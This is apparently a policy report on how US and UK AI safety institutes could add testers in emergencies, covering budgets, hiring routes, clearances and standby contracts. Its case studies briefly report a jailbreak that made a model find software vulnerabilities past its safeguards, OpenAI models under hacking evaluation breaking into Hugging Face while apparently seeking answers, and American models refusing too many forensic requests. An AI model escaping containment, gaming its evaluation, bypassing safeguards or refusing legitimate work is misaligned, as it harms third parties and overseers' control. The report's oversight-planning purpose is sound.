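Before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Even 2,000 hours would occupy a team of ten for five weeks, so a small body could not repeat testing on that scale while ministers waited for a decision.

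Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said officials checked the findings with the NSA and felt they had proof of a danger. After roughly a day of talks, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

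The most useful technical question was whether the jailbreak gave people anything they could not already get from other models. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that answer. A handful of testers from an independent body could probably have checked it in a day or two, assuming they had the Amazon report and ordinary accounts with the other developers.

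CAISI was well placed to do this because it had apparently tested the model only days before the order, though it had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, then the centre's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the order was already in force.

Lifting the controls took 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. No public record separates testing time from negotiation time, so a shortage of testers may have added a few days. In the original decision, the centre was limited by its lack of authority rather than by a shortage of testers. In August, five senators were still asking, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which agencies and officials evaluate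 a model's risks and decide on restrictions.

According to the same letter, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration, while the Anthropic case was still open. A plan should therefore allow for two emergencies at once. Staffing three round-the-clock seats for each would take 26 to 30 people, close to the American centre's entire staff.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

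The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested on their hacking skills and were apparently looking for the answers. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware. The senators' letter says the company used a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests during the forensic work. A public body could have the same trouble, so it should arrange access in advance to a model that will analyse attacks.

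Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Before then, government testers with only Hugging Face's evidence would not have known which models to examine, however many testers there were.

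Companies and private researchers did the publicly known technical work. OpenAI investigated with Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess independently how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI and the two organisations published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

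The American government's public role was small. The White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026), and the FBI declined to comment. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI was facing a Republican-led Senate investigation. OpenAI named no government body among the investigators, though officials may have helped privately. It did cite UK AISI's evaluation of the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, so the institute's routine testing was useful in an emergency it had no public role in investigating.

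Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident showed how urgent CAISI's mission was, and estimated that the centre needed close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. That money would pay for many more testers, but OpenAI would still decide whether they saw its logs.

If OpenAI had opened its records, a government team could quickly have run short of staff. To cover one seat around the clock and two posts during office hours for the six and a half weeks until the reports came out, the team would have needed seven people, or about 45 person-weeks of work. Seven people is nearly a quarter of the American centre's staff, and its director resigned during that period. A week after first describing the incident, OpenAI reported that the models had used accounts on four other services during it, which would have given the team four more sets of records to examine.

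## Paying for more permanent staff or for standby experts

A body with too few staff to meet the likely demand can hire more permanent employees or pay outside experts to stand by. Permanent employees cost the same in a quiet year as in a bad one, but they also do the ordinary testing that any crisis response relies on. Standby experts cost little until the body calls them, and then each supplies only a few weeks of work. The two options are easier to compare for the American centre, because several groups have published figures for what it would cost to enlarge it.

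### What a larger American centre would cost

In 2026 IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the centre, then called CAISI. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, with little time left to work with industry or foreign partners. The equipped version, at up to $84 million, would carry out all the centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025.

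Both prices use the same rate as the earlier estimate of the centre's staff, about $350,000 for each employee, or $454,000 including overheads, contracts and computing. IFP adds 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing, or 18 per cent in total.

Dividing each budget by $454,000 per person gives about 57 staff for the limited centre and 185 for the equipped one. At IFP's ratio of six to ten technical staff for each support worker, the limited centre would have 49 to 52 technical staff and the equipped one 159 to 168. These figures are inferences from the budget totals and assume that everyone costs the same. IFP admits that its flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

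IFP's rate of $454,000 a post looks about right. For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested 34 new AI posts and $16.053 million to expand the centre, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing. That is $472,000 a post, within 4 per cent of IFP's figure.

IFP may still have set the equipped budget too low. It allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, enough for about 70 people if all of it is spent on staff. IFP expects many of them to move to other work once the first tests exist. But Mythos outgrew UK AISI's simulated network attacks within weeks, so the people who build tests may never be free to move.

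The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a bigger organisation called CAISI+. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The annual cost is $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, about twice IFP's figure, partly because CAISI+ would have its own highly secure computing facility. CAISI+ would also have an emergency role, and its director could send warnings straight to the President.

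If a government approves permanent posts during a crisis, most of the new staff will arrive too late to help with it. The memo's timetable puts the recruitment of technical staff 12 to 18 months after the start, and full capacity later still. UK AISI also grew slowly, by fewer than three people a month. At that rate, adding fifty would take about a year and a half.

### Where the funding proposals stand

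The budget request would raise the centre's total to $27 million, almost exactly what IFP's limited version would cost. $11 million of the new money would go to evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The White House made the request in April, two months before the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

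Congress has not yet passed a Commerce Department budget for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft is dated 12 November. A summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, more than the $853.9 million the White House requested, but does not list the centre's share.

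In the meantime the government is running on a stopgap law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. The proposal includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for Commerce. Stopgap laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate and stop them from starting new activities. If this one is extended, the centre will probably spend nearly half the financial year at its old rate of $10 million. ABC News was still reporting that figure five days after the November elections.

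The AI Security and Innovation Act would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The figure is $7 million below the White House's request. Transformer attributes the gap to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which is $20 million for the centre.

According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. A second amendment, also withdrawn, would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap could leave the centre with money for specialists but no permission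 to employ them.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June, but it has not become law. Obernolte's $100 million is still in the draft Great American AI Act, a much broader bill that its sponsors have been trying to pass in pieces. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one piece, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

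The $100 million has some support in both parties. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the amendment. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but neither of them committed to a sum.

| Proposal | Annual funding | Staff it could support | Position in December 2026 |
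|---|---|---|---|
| Current rate | $10m | 22 | Likely to continue under the stopgap law |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m | 44 | Approved in committee, not law |
| Limited centre (IFP) | $26m | 57 | Think-tank estimate |
| White House budget request | $27m | 59 | Awaiting a full-year budget |
| CAISI+ (Federation of American Scientists) | $67m–$155m, plus set-up | 80–150 technical staff | Think-tank proposal |
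| Equipped centre (IFP) | $84m | 185 | Think-tank estimate |
| Obernolte's figure | $100m | 220 | Amendment withdrawn, still in a draft bill |

The staff numbers use IFP's rate, except for CAISI+, where they come from the memo.

### Faster routes to money

If Congress does not act, the quickest large source of money is NIST's own research account, which IFP puts at about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 per cent of it flexible. Raising the centre's funding from $10 million to $27 million would take about 2 per cent of the $725 million that the House bill provides for NIST research outside local projects.

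However, other laboratories would have to give up that money while their own budgets were falling. The House figure is a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Last year's budget instructions may also be an obstacle. Federal Budget IQ quotes them as setting aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre. NIST's lawyers might read "up to" as a limit, so its director should settle the question with the appropriations committees before an emergency.

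The Commerce Department also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. IFP suggests using it for one-off investments or surge capacity. The fund suits computers, software and short contracts better than permanent salaries, for which the centre would have to find money again the following year. Congress set it up mainly for technology systems and buildings, so the department should check in advance whether the fund can pay for testers.

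Under the Economy Act, one federal agency can pay another to do work for it. In the power-grid example, the Department of Energy could pay the American centre to test the suspect model. Five people working for four weeks would cost about $160,000 at IFP's rate, a trivial sum for a large department. But unless the centre could use the money to hire or borrow people, its existing staff would have to drop other work to do the testing. IFP calls such measures piecemeal and thinks they could not sustain even the limited centre.

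Britain's main equivalent is the Reserve, money the Treasury holds back for costs that departments could not foresee and cannot absorb. UK AISI's parent department would apply on its behalf, and the Treasury would expect the department to look for savings first. Parliament approves the extra spending later, usually in a revised budget early in the calendar year. A department that needs cash before then can borrow it from the separate Contingencies Fund.

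UK AISI may not need either fund for a modest surge. On the earlier estimate, 100 technical staff cost only a little over a fifth of its £66 million budget, so its directors could delay some research grants and spend the money on outside help the same week. They should know beforehand which grants they can still delay.

### Fifty employees or fifty reservists

Fifty permanent specialists at $350,000 each cost $17.5 million a year. If each works 220 days, they supply 11,000 working days at about $1,590 a day. Fifty reservists who each serve 20 days supply 1,000 days, which cost about $1.6 million at the same daily rate.

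A reserve also has fixed costs. If each reservist receives a $10,000 retainer for staying available and two full-time employees run the scheme, that adds $1.2 million, which the government would pay even in a year without a crisis. The total in a crisis year would then be $2.8 million, or about $2,800 for each day served. Experts from AI companies might also charge far more than a government salary, but even at ten times the daily rate, the total would be slightly below the cost of fifty employees.

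Employees are cheaper for steady work. Four or five of them could supply the same 1,000 days over a year for $1.6 million, with no retainers. A reserve costs more, but it can put fifty people to work in the same week.

The harder comparison is with fifty permanent specialists, who could also set aside their usual work for a month. Each year they would cost $14.7 million more than the reserve, but would also do 10,000 days of ordinary work. They are better value if that work is worth at least $1,470 a day, about 92 per cent of what a day of their work costs. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the body has enough useful work for them in quiet months.

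The American centre's current rate pays for about 22 people, less than half the number in IFP's limited version, and its own tests go out of date quickly. Its next several million dollars should go on permanent evaluators. A reserve is better for skills that a body rarely uses. A specialist in electricity grids, for example, might be essential for three weeks and have little to do for the rest of the year.

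The choice also depends on how long the crisis lasts. The four-week power-grid example needs about 370 working days, which fifty reservists could easily supply if enough of them had the right skills. The Hugging Face investigation took about six and a half weeks. Staffing a government team of seven for that long would need at least 12 reservists, because each could serve only four weeks, and some would have to hand over partly read logs to a newcomer. For longer crises, a body needs permanent staff who can work on the problem throughout.

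UK AISI could afford either option more easily than the American centre could. Fifty more technical staff would cost UK AISI about £7 million at the earlier estimate of £140,000 each, which excludes some of the running costs that IFP includes. The whole $2.8 million reserve would take about 3 per cent of UK AISI's regular budget, compared with 28 per cent of the American centre's. To pay for it, the American centre would have to give up about six of the 22 posts it can afford.

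### Why a reserve needs a permanent core

Reservists arrive without accounts, tests or authority to deal with the company concerned. Permanent staff have to provide these and decide who does what. If the permanent staff have everything ready, each reservist might lose three of their 20 days to preparation, and fifty reservists would provide 850 useful days. If the reservists must first build a test and negotiate access to the model, they could easily lose 15 days each. The government would then get 250 useful days for its $2.8 million, at a cost of more than $11,000 each.

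UK AISI's six-day evaluation of Mythos is the best evidence for funding permanent staff first, because it relied on tests that the staff had already built. Fifty equally capable outside experts without such tests might have had nothing to report that week. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends a similar order, with core evaluation work first and full emergency response later.

Supervision also limits how many reservists a body can use. If one experienced employee can direct four reservists, and a body can spare a quarter of its technical staff to do so, it can manage about as many reservists as it has technical staff. On $10 million a year, the American centre could afford 19 or 20 technical staff, so it could direct about 20 reservists, and any others would have to wait for instructions. The $27 million request would pay for 51 to 54 technical staff, just enough to direct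 all fifty reservists. A body that keeps records of its exercises can replace these assumed ratios with its own.

A department could use a one-off fund to call in standby experts, since the cost ends when their work does. Permanent staff need funding every year, which in the United States means persuading Congress before the emergency.

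## Bringing in outside experts by appointment, secondment and contract

Money for outside experts does little good if the crisis ends before they can start. The body must first find the right person, appoint them legally, clear them to see secret material, give them equipment and accounts, and get them access to the model. In the United States this usually takes months. A body that does most of it in advance can cut the wait to a few days.

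### From the phone call to useful work

Finding the right expert takes an hour or two if the body keeps a list of names, and can take weeks if it doesn't. LawAI's interviewees said federal hiring teams are often short of staff even in normal times, and many recruiters know too little about AI to judge candidates quickly. Degrees are an unreliable guide, because some very good AI researchers have no advanced degree. Agencies also hire separately, so several could call the same few people. It would be quicker for the body's own evaluators to choose candidates and pass their names to the recruiters.

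The legal appointment sets the expert's pay, duties and ethics obligations. LawAI found that even the expedited American appointment routes routinely take three to six months.

Security checks come next, though an expert can often start before they finish, working only with unclassified material. In the United States, decisions to allow an early start took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk ones between April and June, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting. About 80 per cent of people start this way, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data.

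LawAI says that issuing a building pass, laptop and accounts normally takes a few more weeks. Access to the model then depends on the developer. A testing agreement might cover only the body's own employees, and a developer might object to a tester who usually works for a competitor. The body should settle both points when it negotiates the agreement.

| Step | With nothing prepared | With preparation |
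|---|---|---|
| Finding the person | Days to weeks | An hour or two |
| Legal appointment | Three to six months on most US routes | Already complete |
| Clearance | Several months for Secret; six months to over a year for Top Secret with compartmented access | Already complete |
| Equipment and accounts | A few weeks | A day |
| Access to the model | Days to months | A day, if the agreement covers outside experts |

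The first column of times draws mainly on LawAI, and the second is an estimate of what a well-prepared body could manage.

The order of the steps also affects how soon an expert can start. Suppose that in the four-week power-grid crisis the American centre needs one more expert for unclassified work. Finding someone takes two days, and completing a fast appointment and the early checks together takes another 11. If the centre only then orders a laptop and accounts, which take 14 more days, the expert starts on the last day of the crisis. If it orders them on the day it chooses the person, the expert gets 12 days of work. If it has a spare laptop and account ready, the expert gets 15.

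### Appointments in the United States

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university, a non-profit organisation or a federally funded research centre lend an agency an employee who has worked there for at least 90 days. The agency and the lender negotiate whether the agency pays all, part or none of the salary, and a charitable foundation can reimburse the lender. An assignment can last up to two years, with one extension of up to two more, and can be intermittent, with the person working as the agency needs them.

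For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, cannot lend staff under the Act, and independent researchers don't qualify either. METR and Redwood Research, which assessed the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, probably qualify. The paperwork takes three to six months on average and sometimes a year.

An agency can certify a non-profit to lend it staff only when it has a particular person to borrow, but the certification is then permanent and other agencies may be able to rely on it. The American centre could therefore borrow one person from each likely non-profit for a small job in a quiet month, so that certification is already done when a crisis comes. The non-profit can still end an assignment at any time, though federal guidance suggests 30 days' notice where possible.

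Almost any agency can also appoint an outside expert or consultant, including someone from a company. LawAI thinks this could be quick, but agencies must check that each job is within legal limits. Appointees may not do the work of regular employees or fill in for missing staff. This is a serious problem for the American centre, whose regular employees test models. It could appoint an electrical engineer to explain how a grid control room works, but its lawyers might well refuse to let it appoint an extra evaluator for the night shift.

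At 2025 rates, the agency can pay an expert at most about $163,000 a year, or roughly $12,500 for 20 days. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000 a year, or more than $38,000 for 20 days. An expert can waive government pay and keep their normal salary from their employer, so the appointment may cost the agency almost nothing. The appointment can continue indefinitely if the work has no regular schedule.

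Schedule A is a set of exceptions to the normal competition for federal jobs. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, decides which posts qualify. Four of the exceptions could help in an AI crisis:

| Schedule A exception | Who qualifies | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critical hiring need | Anyone suitable, including company staff | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 |
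| University faculty | Faculty of accredited colleges and universities | 130 working days a year |
| Technical experts | Scientific, professional or technical specialists | None, if they work irregularly for under 1,040 hours a year |
| Exchange programmes | People in a scheme the agency has set up, for example with industry | Four years |

The exception for a critical hiring need suits a crisis best. LawAI thinks an agency could complete the appointment in days or a couple of weeks, although Schedule A hiring usually takes weeks or months. The person can do the same work as regular staff. The 60-day limit would have covered the six and a half weeks of the Hugging Face investigation, but someone who had used all 60 days could not return under the same exception for a second crisis that year. The government has to pay the full salary, because Schedule A doesn't allow cost-sharing or unpaid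 work.

OPM can add hiring exceptions without asking Congress, and LawAI suggests one for AI security experts. LawAI would prefer a new hiring power from Congress, which could also allow higher pay. An OPM exception would probably come sooner, so there is a good case for requesting one now and pursuing legislation separately.

Many of these appointments can carry Special Government Employee status, which is available to people whom the agency expects to serve no more than 130 days in any 365 (26 weeks of full-time work). The main attraction is that a company can keep paying its employee while the government also pays them. The status also relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules, but it does not speed up a clearance. If a crisis lasts longer than expected, the person keeps the status for the rest of that year, and the agency reconsiders it for the next.

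The American centre could also borrow federal employees from other agencies, an arrangement known as a detail. IFP lists details as a stopgap, including ones in which the lending agency keeps paying the salary. The law normally allows the lending agency to keep paying only if the work also serves its own purposes or costs it very little. The two agencies agree how long the detail lasts.

Detailing officials from other agencies could be the quickest way to bring in experts, because they may already have clearances and know how government works. But the agencies with the right specialists would probably be dealing with the same emergency. The agencies in the centre's TRAINS Taskforce could agree in advance which people each would lend and for how long.

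Other American programmes are less suited to emergencies. OPM has approved faster direct hiring for technical AI jobs through 2028, but Mahmood says attracting good candidates is harder than selecting them. The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, recruits cohorts of 1,000 technologists for one or two years and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Agencies pay the fellows' salaries, so the American centre would need money for each fellow it took on. The Pentagon can borrow staff from companies through an exchange scheme. Mahmood and LawAI want Congress to give civilian agencies a similar scheme, and LawAI would limit the borrowed employees' tasks to reduce the risk of corporate influence.

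### Getting a security clearance

If the evidence is secret, getting a security clearance is usually the slowest step. LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information, which agencies restrict to named groups of people, takes at least six months and often a year or more.

Official averages for 2026 are somewhat better. The Performance Accountability Council's figures for January to March show 85 days from start to finish for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, and 148 for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret. However, these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported longer times for defence contractors' staff, using all cases:

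| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The decision takes more than half the time at both levels. A crisis fast track that only moved investigators to urgent cases would not shorten this stage, which is the longest.

Planners should treat all these figures with caution. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found significant reliability problems in the official data. The two council reports also give different figures for the backlog of investigations in mid-2026, about 121,000 cases in one and more than 152,000 in the other. Both show the backlog rising, which could lengthen waits again.

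Non-citizens cannot get an American clearance, although agencies sometimes grant them limited access. This excludes many of the people the government would want, since non-citizens earned 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Schedule A allows agencies to hire a non-citizen when no qualified citizen is available, so the American centre could still use some of these researchers in its unclassified evaluations. It would have to divide the work so that they never needed the secret evidence.

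Past drug use also excludes some citizens and deters others from applying. Agencies often reject people who have used illegal drugs in the previous year, including marijuana that was legal in their state. LawAI recommends shortening that period or granting waivers for critical specialists, under consistent rules.

LawAI's main remedies for clearance delays are interim clearances and better recognition by agencies of each other's clearances. An interim clearance lets someone start work after a first review, which can save several months. One interviewee said the Defense Department had recently begun issuing them in days or weeks. But some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little of the work. A planner should therefore ask which files an interim holder could open.

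LawAI's interviewees described waits of weeks or months for one agency to recognize a clearance from another, even when the clearance was at or above the level needed. Within the War Department, formerly the Defense Department, the same step takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. This suggests that differing rules and separate records contribute more to the delay between agencies than the time needed to check a person.

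The surest remedy is to give experts security clearances before a crisis. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 50 experts would cost at least $250,000. That is 2.5 per cent of the American centre's annual $10 million, and worth spending to avoid waiting months for them in an emergency.

### Buying the work under contract

A contract lets a body buy work from a company without making the company's staff officials. It avoids many of the limits on appointments, but a new contract can be just as slow. LawAI notes that American agencies sometimes take two years to select a supplier under the ordinary rules.

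A call-off contract lets the body do most of the slow contracting work before a crisis. The body agrees prices and terms with one or more approved suppliers, without fixing how much work it will buy, then places orders as it needs them. Americans call this an indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity contract. Setting one up takes several months or more. LawAI's interviewees said each order then takes weeks, or at most one to two months.

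Two months is still too long for the power-grid crisis. The body could shorten the wait by writing the first order into the contract, for example ten days' work by three named people, so that the director could start it with a signature. It should also approve more than one supplier, because one may be too busy and another may have built the model under investigation. Having suppliers compete for each order can lower the price but takes time, so the body could do this only for work that will last more than a few weeks.

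Crisis clauses in contracts also let an agency move its existing contractors, who already have clearances and accounts, on to an emergency. One of LawAI's interviewees said such clauses were common. Before a crisis, agencies need to check how the clauses are worded and which skills the contracts cover. Alliant 2, a large government-wide contract, covers AI, but it seems aimed mostly at modernising ordinary computer systems.

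A body can also pay a retainer to keep particular experts available. In the cheapest version, which LawAI calls a "zero-hour" arrangement, the experts complete their checks in advance and bill only for the hours they work. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's advance contracts for disaster supplies and services work similarly. But experts who aren't paid to wait may put another client first, so a body that needs a guaranteed response should expect to pay a standing fee.

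If no contract is in place, American agencies can skip full competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency". They need not advertise the contract, and a rival's protest doesn't automatically stop the work. The supplier's staff still need security clearances, and so does the company itself if it is new to secret work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) aims to vet 90 per cent of such companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork.

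Agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Energy can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many purchasing rules. The Commerce Department generally cannot, but this limits the American centre less than it might seem, because these agreements are meant for research and prototypes and can take longer to negotiate than an ordinary contract.

Contractors may run tests, read logs and recommend a response, but they may not make the government's decisions or direct its employees. The agency must also have staff who understand the work well enough to judge the contractors' findings and reject them if necessary, so a centre with about 30 people can't hand over a whole investigation.

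### Firms on standby: the EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a working example of call-off contracts for emergencies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the scheme, which pays private companies to help EU countries, EU institutions and some neighbouring countries respond to major cyber attacks. In August 2025 the European Commission promised €36 million for it (*ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025).

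ENISA checks who owns each supplier, to keep out companies controlled by ineligible countries. To avoid paying for standby time that nobody uses, it can convert unused emergency services into work on preventing and preparing for incidents, according to its *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. An AI body could likewise have its outside experts use spare days to write new tests or practise with its software.

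For the standby contract for EU institutions, ENISA chose three companies from fourteen bidders and ranked them (ENISA, 2026). The companies are from Croatia, Romania and Belgium, and ENISA can order work from them without a new competition. The contract can run for three years and is worth up to €1.2 million. At an assumed rate of €1,500 per expert per day, the full amount would buy 800 days of work, enough for a little more than two crises on the scale of the power-grid example. A second notice (ENISA, 2026) describes a separate contract for Poland, with two ranked suppliers and a limit of €900,000.

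The second-ranked company on the EU institutions' contract expects to subcontract 80 per cent of the work by value. A body that buys AI testing this way should ask for the names of the people who will do the work, since the winning company may not employ them. It should also write response times into the contract, such as a call back within four hours and three people at work within two days.

Setting up the Reserve took longer than planned. It was due to start operating by late 2025, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). ENISA signed the Polish contract on 31 March 2026 and the one for EU institutions on 16 April, more than five weeks after choosing the winners. In mid-2026, ENISA's *Public Procurement* page still listed an open tender for services to member states.

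ENISA's attempt to buy help for Ukraine went worse. Existing support had ended suddenly, and ENISA used an urgent procedure because ordinary purchasing typically takes eight months. It received four bids for a seven-month contract worth €250,000 but closed the competition without choosing a winner, according to a notice published in June (ENISA, 2026). The notice lists the reason only as "other". ENISA had prepared its case for urgency before Moldova's elections in September 2025, at least nine months before the result was published.

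Ukraine later joined the Reserve and can now request its help, according to *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). But the tender for non-EU countries was still in progress in mid-2026. A government joining any shared scheme should ask whether a signed contract already covers it.

The Reserve is better evidence about buying expertise than about using it. Many companies sell help responding to cyber attacks, but few can test frontier AI models, so an AI body might get three suitable bids where ENISA got 14. Some of those three might come from companies with close ties to the models' developers.

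### The British routes

UK AISI has simpler options. Private companies can second staff to it as easily as universities can. The secondee usually stays on their employer's payroll, and the institute reimburses all or part of the cost. The secondment agreement sets the end date, the secondee's duties and the rules on confidential information. It should also require notice and a handover if the employer recalls the secondee early. If the two organisations have a standard agreement ready, a secondment could start within weeks.

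The institute can also employ someone for a fixed term. Civil service posts normally require open competition, but the recruitment rules allow temporary appointments of up to two years without it. The director could therefore appoint a known specialist directly, once the department had approved the exception. The specialist would become a civil servant and so could do the full range of the institute's work and access its systems. The institute would pay the whole salary, and its £145,000 ceiling would put off some candidates.

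Contractors can be quicker if the government already has a suitable call-off contract, known in Britain as a framework agreement, but they cost more. Each member of UK AISI's technical staff costs about £640 a working day, based on the earlier estimate of £140,000 a year. A contractor at an assumed rate of £1,200 a day would cost nearly twice as much. The difference over 20 days is about £11,000, which hardly matters in a crisis, but over a year it would pay for most of another employee.

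British law also allows a buyer to award a contract without competition in cases of extreme urgency, if it could not have foreseen the need. A body that had received years of warnings about AI emergencies might struggle to show this. It could argue that it did not know when an incident would happen or what kind it would be, but a framework agreement would avoid that dispute.

British vetting has four main levels:

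| Level | What it is for | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record | Days to a few weeks |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Posts close to public figures, or sensitive sites and information | About 25 days |
| Security Check | Regular access to secret material | About 25 days |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to top secret material | About 95 days |

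The times for the upper three levels are the vetting service's past targets for most cases, and in some years it has missed them by a wide margin. A Security Check that meets its 25-day target is still much faster than the American averages for Secret clearance, but it could easily be the longest single wait for an outside expert joining UK AISI.

Residence requirements can be a bigger obstacle than the time vetting takes. Developed Vetting usually requires ten years' residence in Britain, twice as long as a Security Check. A British researcher who has spent the past four years at a company in San Francisco may therefore be harder to clear than a foreign colleague who stayed in London. Before putting likely experts on a crisis list, the institute should ask where they have lived. It could also agree in advance with the new vetting agency how many urgent cases the agency would prioritise.

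### Choosing a route and knowing when to switch

The best route depends on where the expert works, how soon the body needs them and whether they will do ordinary testing. The speeds in the table assume the body has not already completed the appointment. Most of the American figures come from LawAI. The figures for staff details and the British routes are estimates.

| Route | Speed | Who pays | Scope | Sign that it is failing |
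|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (US) | Three to six months | Negotiable | Most technical work; no company staff | Lawyers are still exchanging drafts after two weeks |
| Expert or consultant (US) | Weeks to months | Agency, or the employer if the expert waives pay | Special skills that regular staff lack | Reviewers keep narrowing the job |
| Schedule A, critical need (US) | Days to weeks at best | Agency | Ordinary testing, for up to 60 days | No successor by day 40 |
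| Detail from another agency (US) | Days to weeks | Either agency | Any suitable work | The clearance has not transferred after a week |
| Existing call-off contract | Weeks to two months in the US | Agency | Testing and advice, but no government decisions | The supplier offers different people from those it named |
| New contract | Several months; about eight at ENISA | Agency | Testing and advice, but no government decisions | Few bidders pass the ownership or security checks |
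| Secondment (UK) | Weeks | Shared or institute | Most technical work, including by company staff | The lender asks to delay the start |
| Fixed-term appointment (UK) | Weeks to months | Institute | The institute's full range of work | The department has not approved the exception within a week |
| Contractor under a framework (UK) | Days to weeks | Institute | Testing and advice | Staff spend more time explaining the task than checking results |

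For an essential skill, the body should seek experts by two routes at once, such as a detail and a call-off order, and cancel the slower one when the first expert begins work. It should also count how many experts have opened the logs or run a test, because the number of signed appointments can be high while nobody is working. If 12 people have signed but only three have started after a week, the director should find out which step is delaying the other nine before recruiting anyone else.

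## Setting up a reserve of AI experts

A reserve corps is a pool of outside experts whom a government vets and trains in advance so that it can call them up in a crisis. This lets the government do the slow work of appointing and clearing people before the emergency, and for a whole group at once. American think tanks, commissions and members of Congress have proposed several such reserves, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered one.

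### The reserve that President Trump ordered

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It makes OPM, the federal personnel agency, responsible for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult the War and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and several White House offices.

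The one-sentence instruction doesn't specify how many people the reserve should have, what they would earn or who could call them up. OPM had 120 days, until 3 October, but only to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, and a planning meeting might be enough to do that. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's fact sheet about the memorandum, used the stronger word "establishing". The memorandum provides no money, and everything in it depends on what Congress appropriates.

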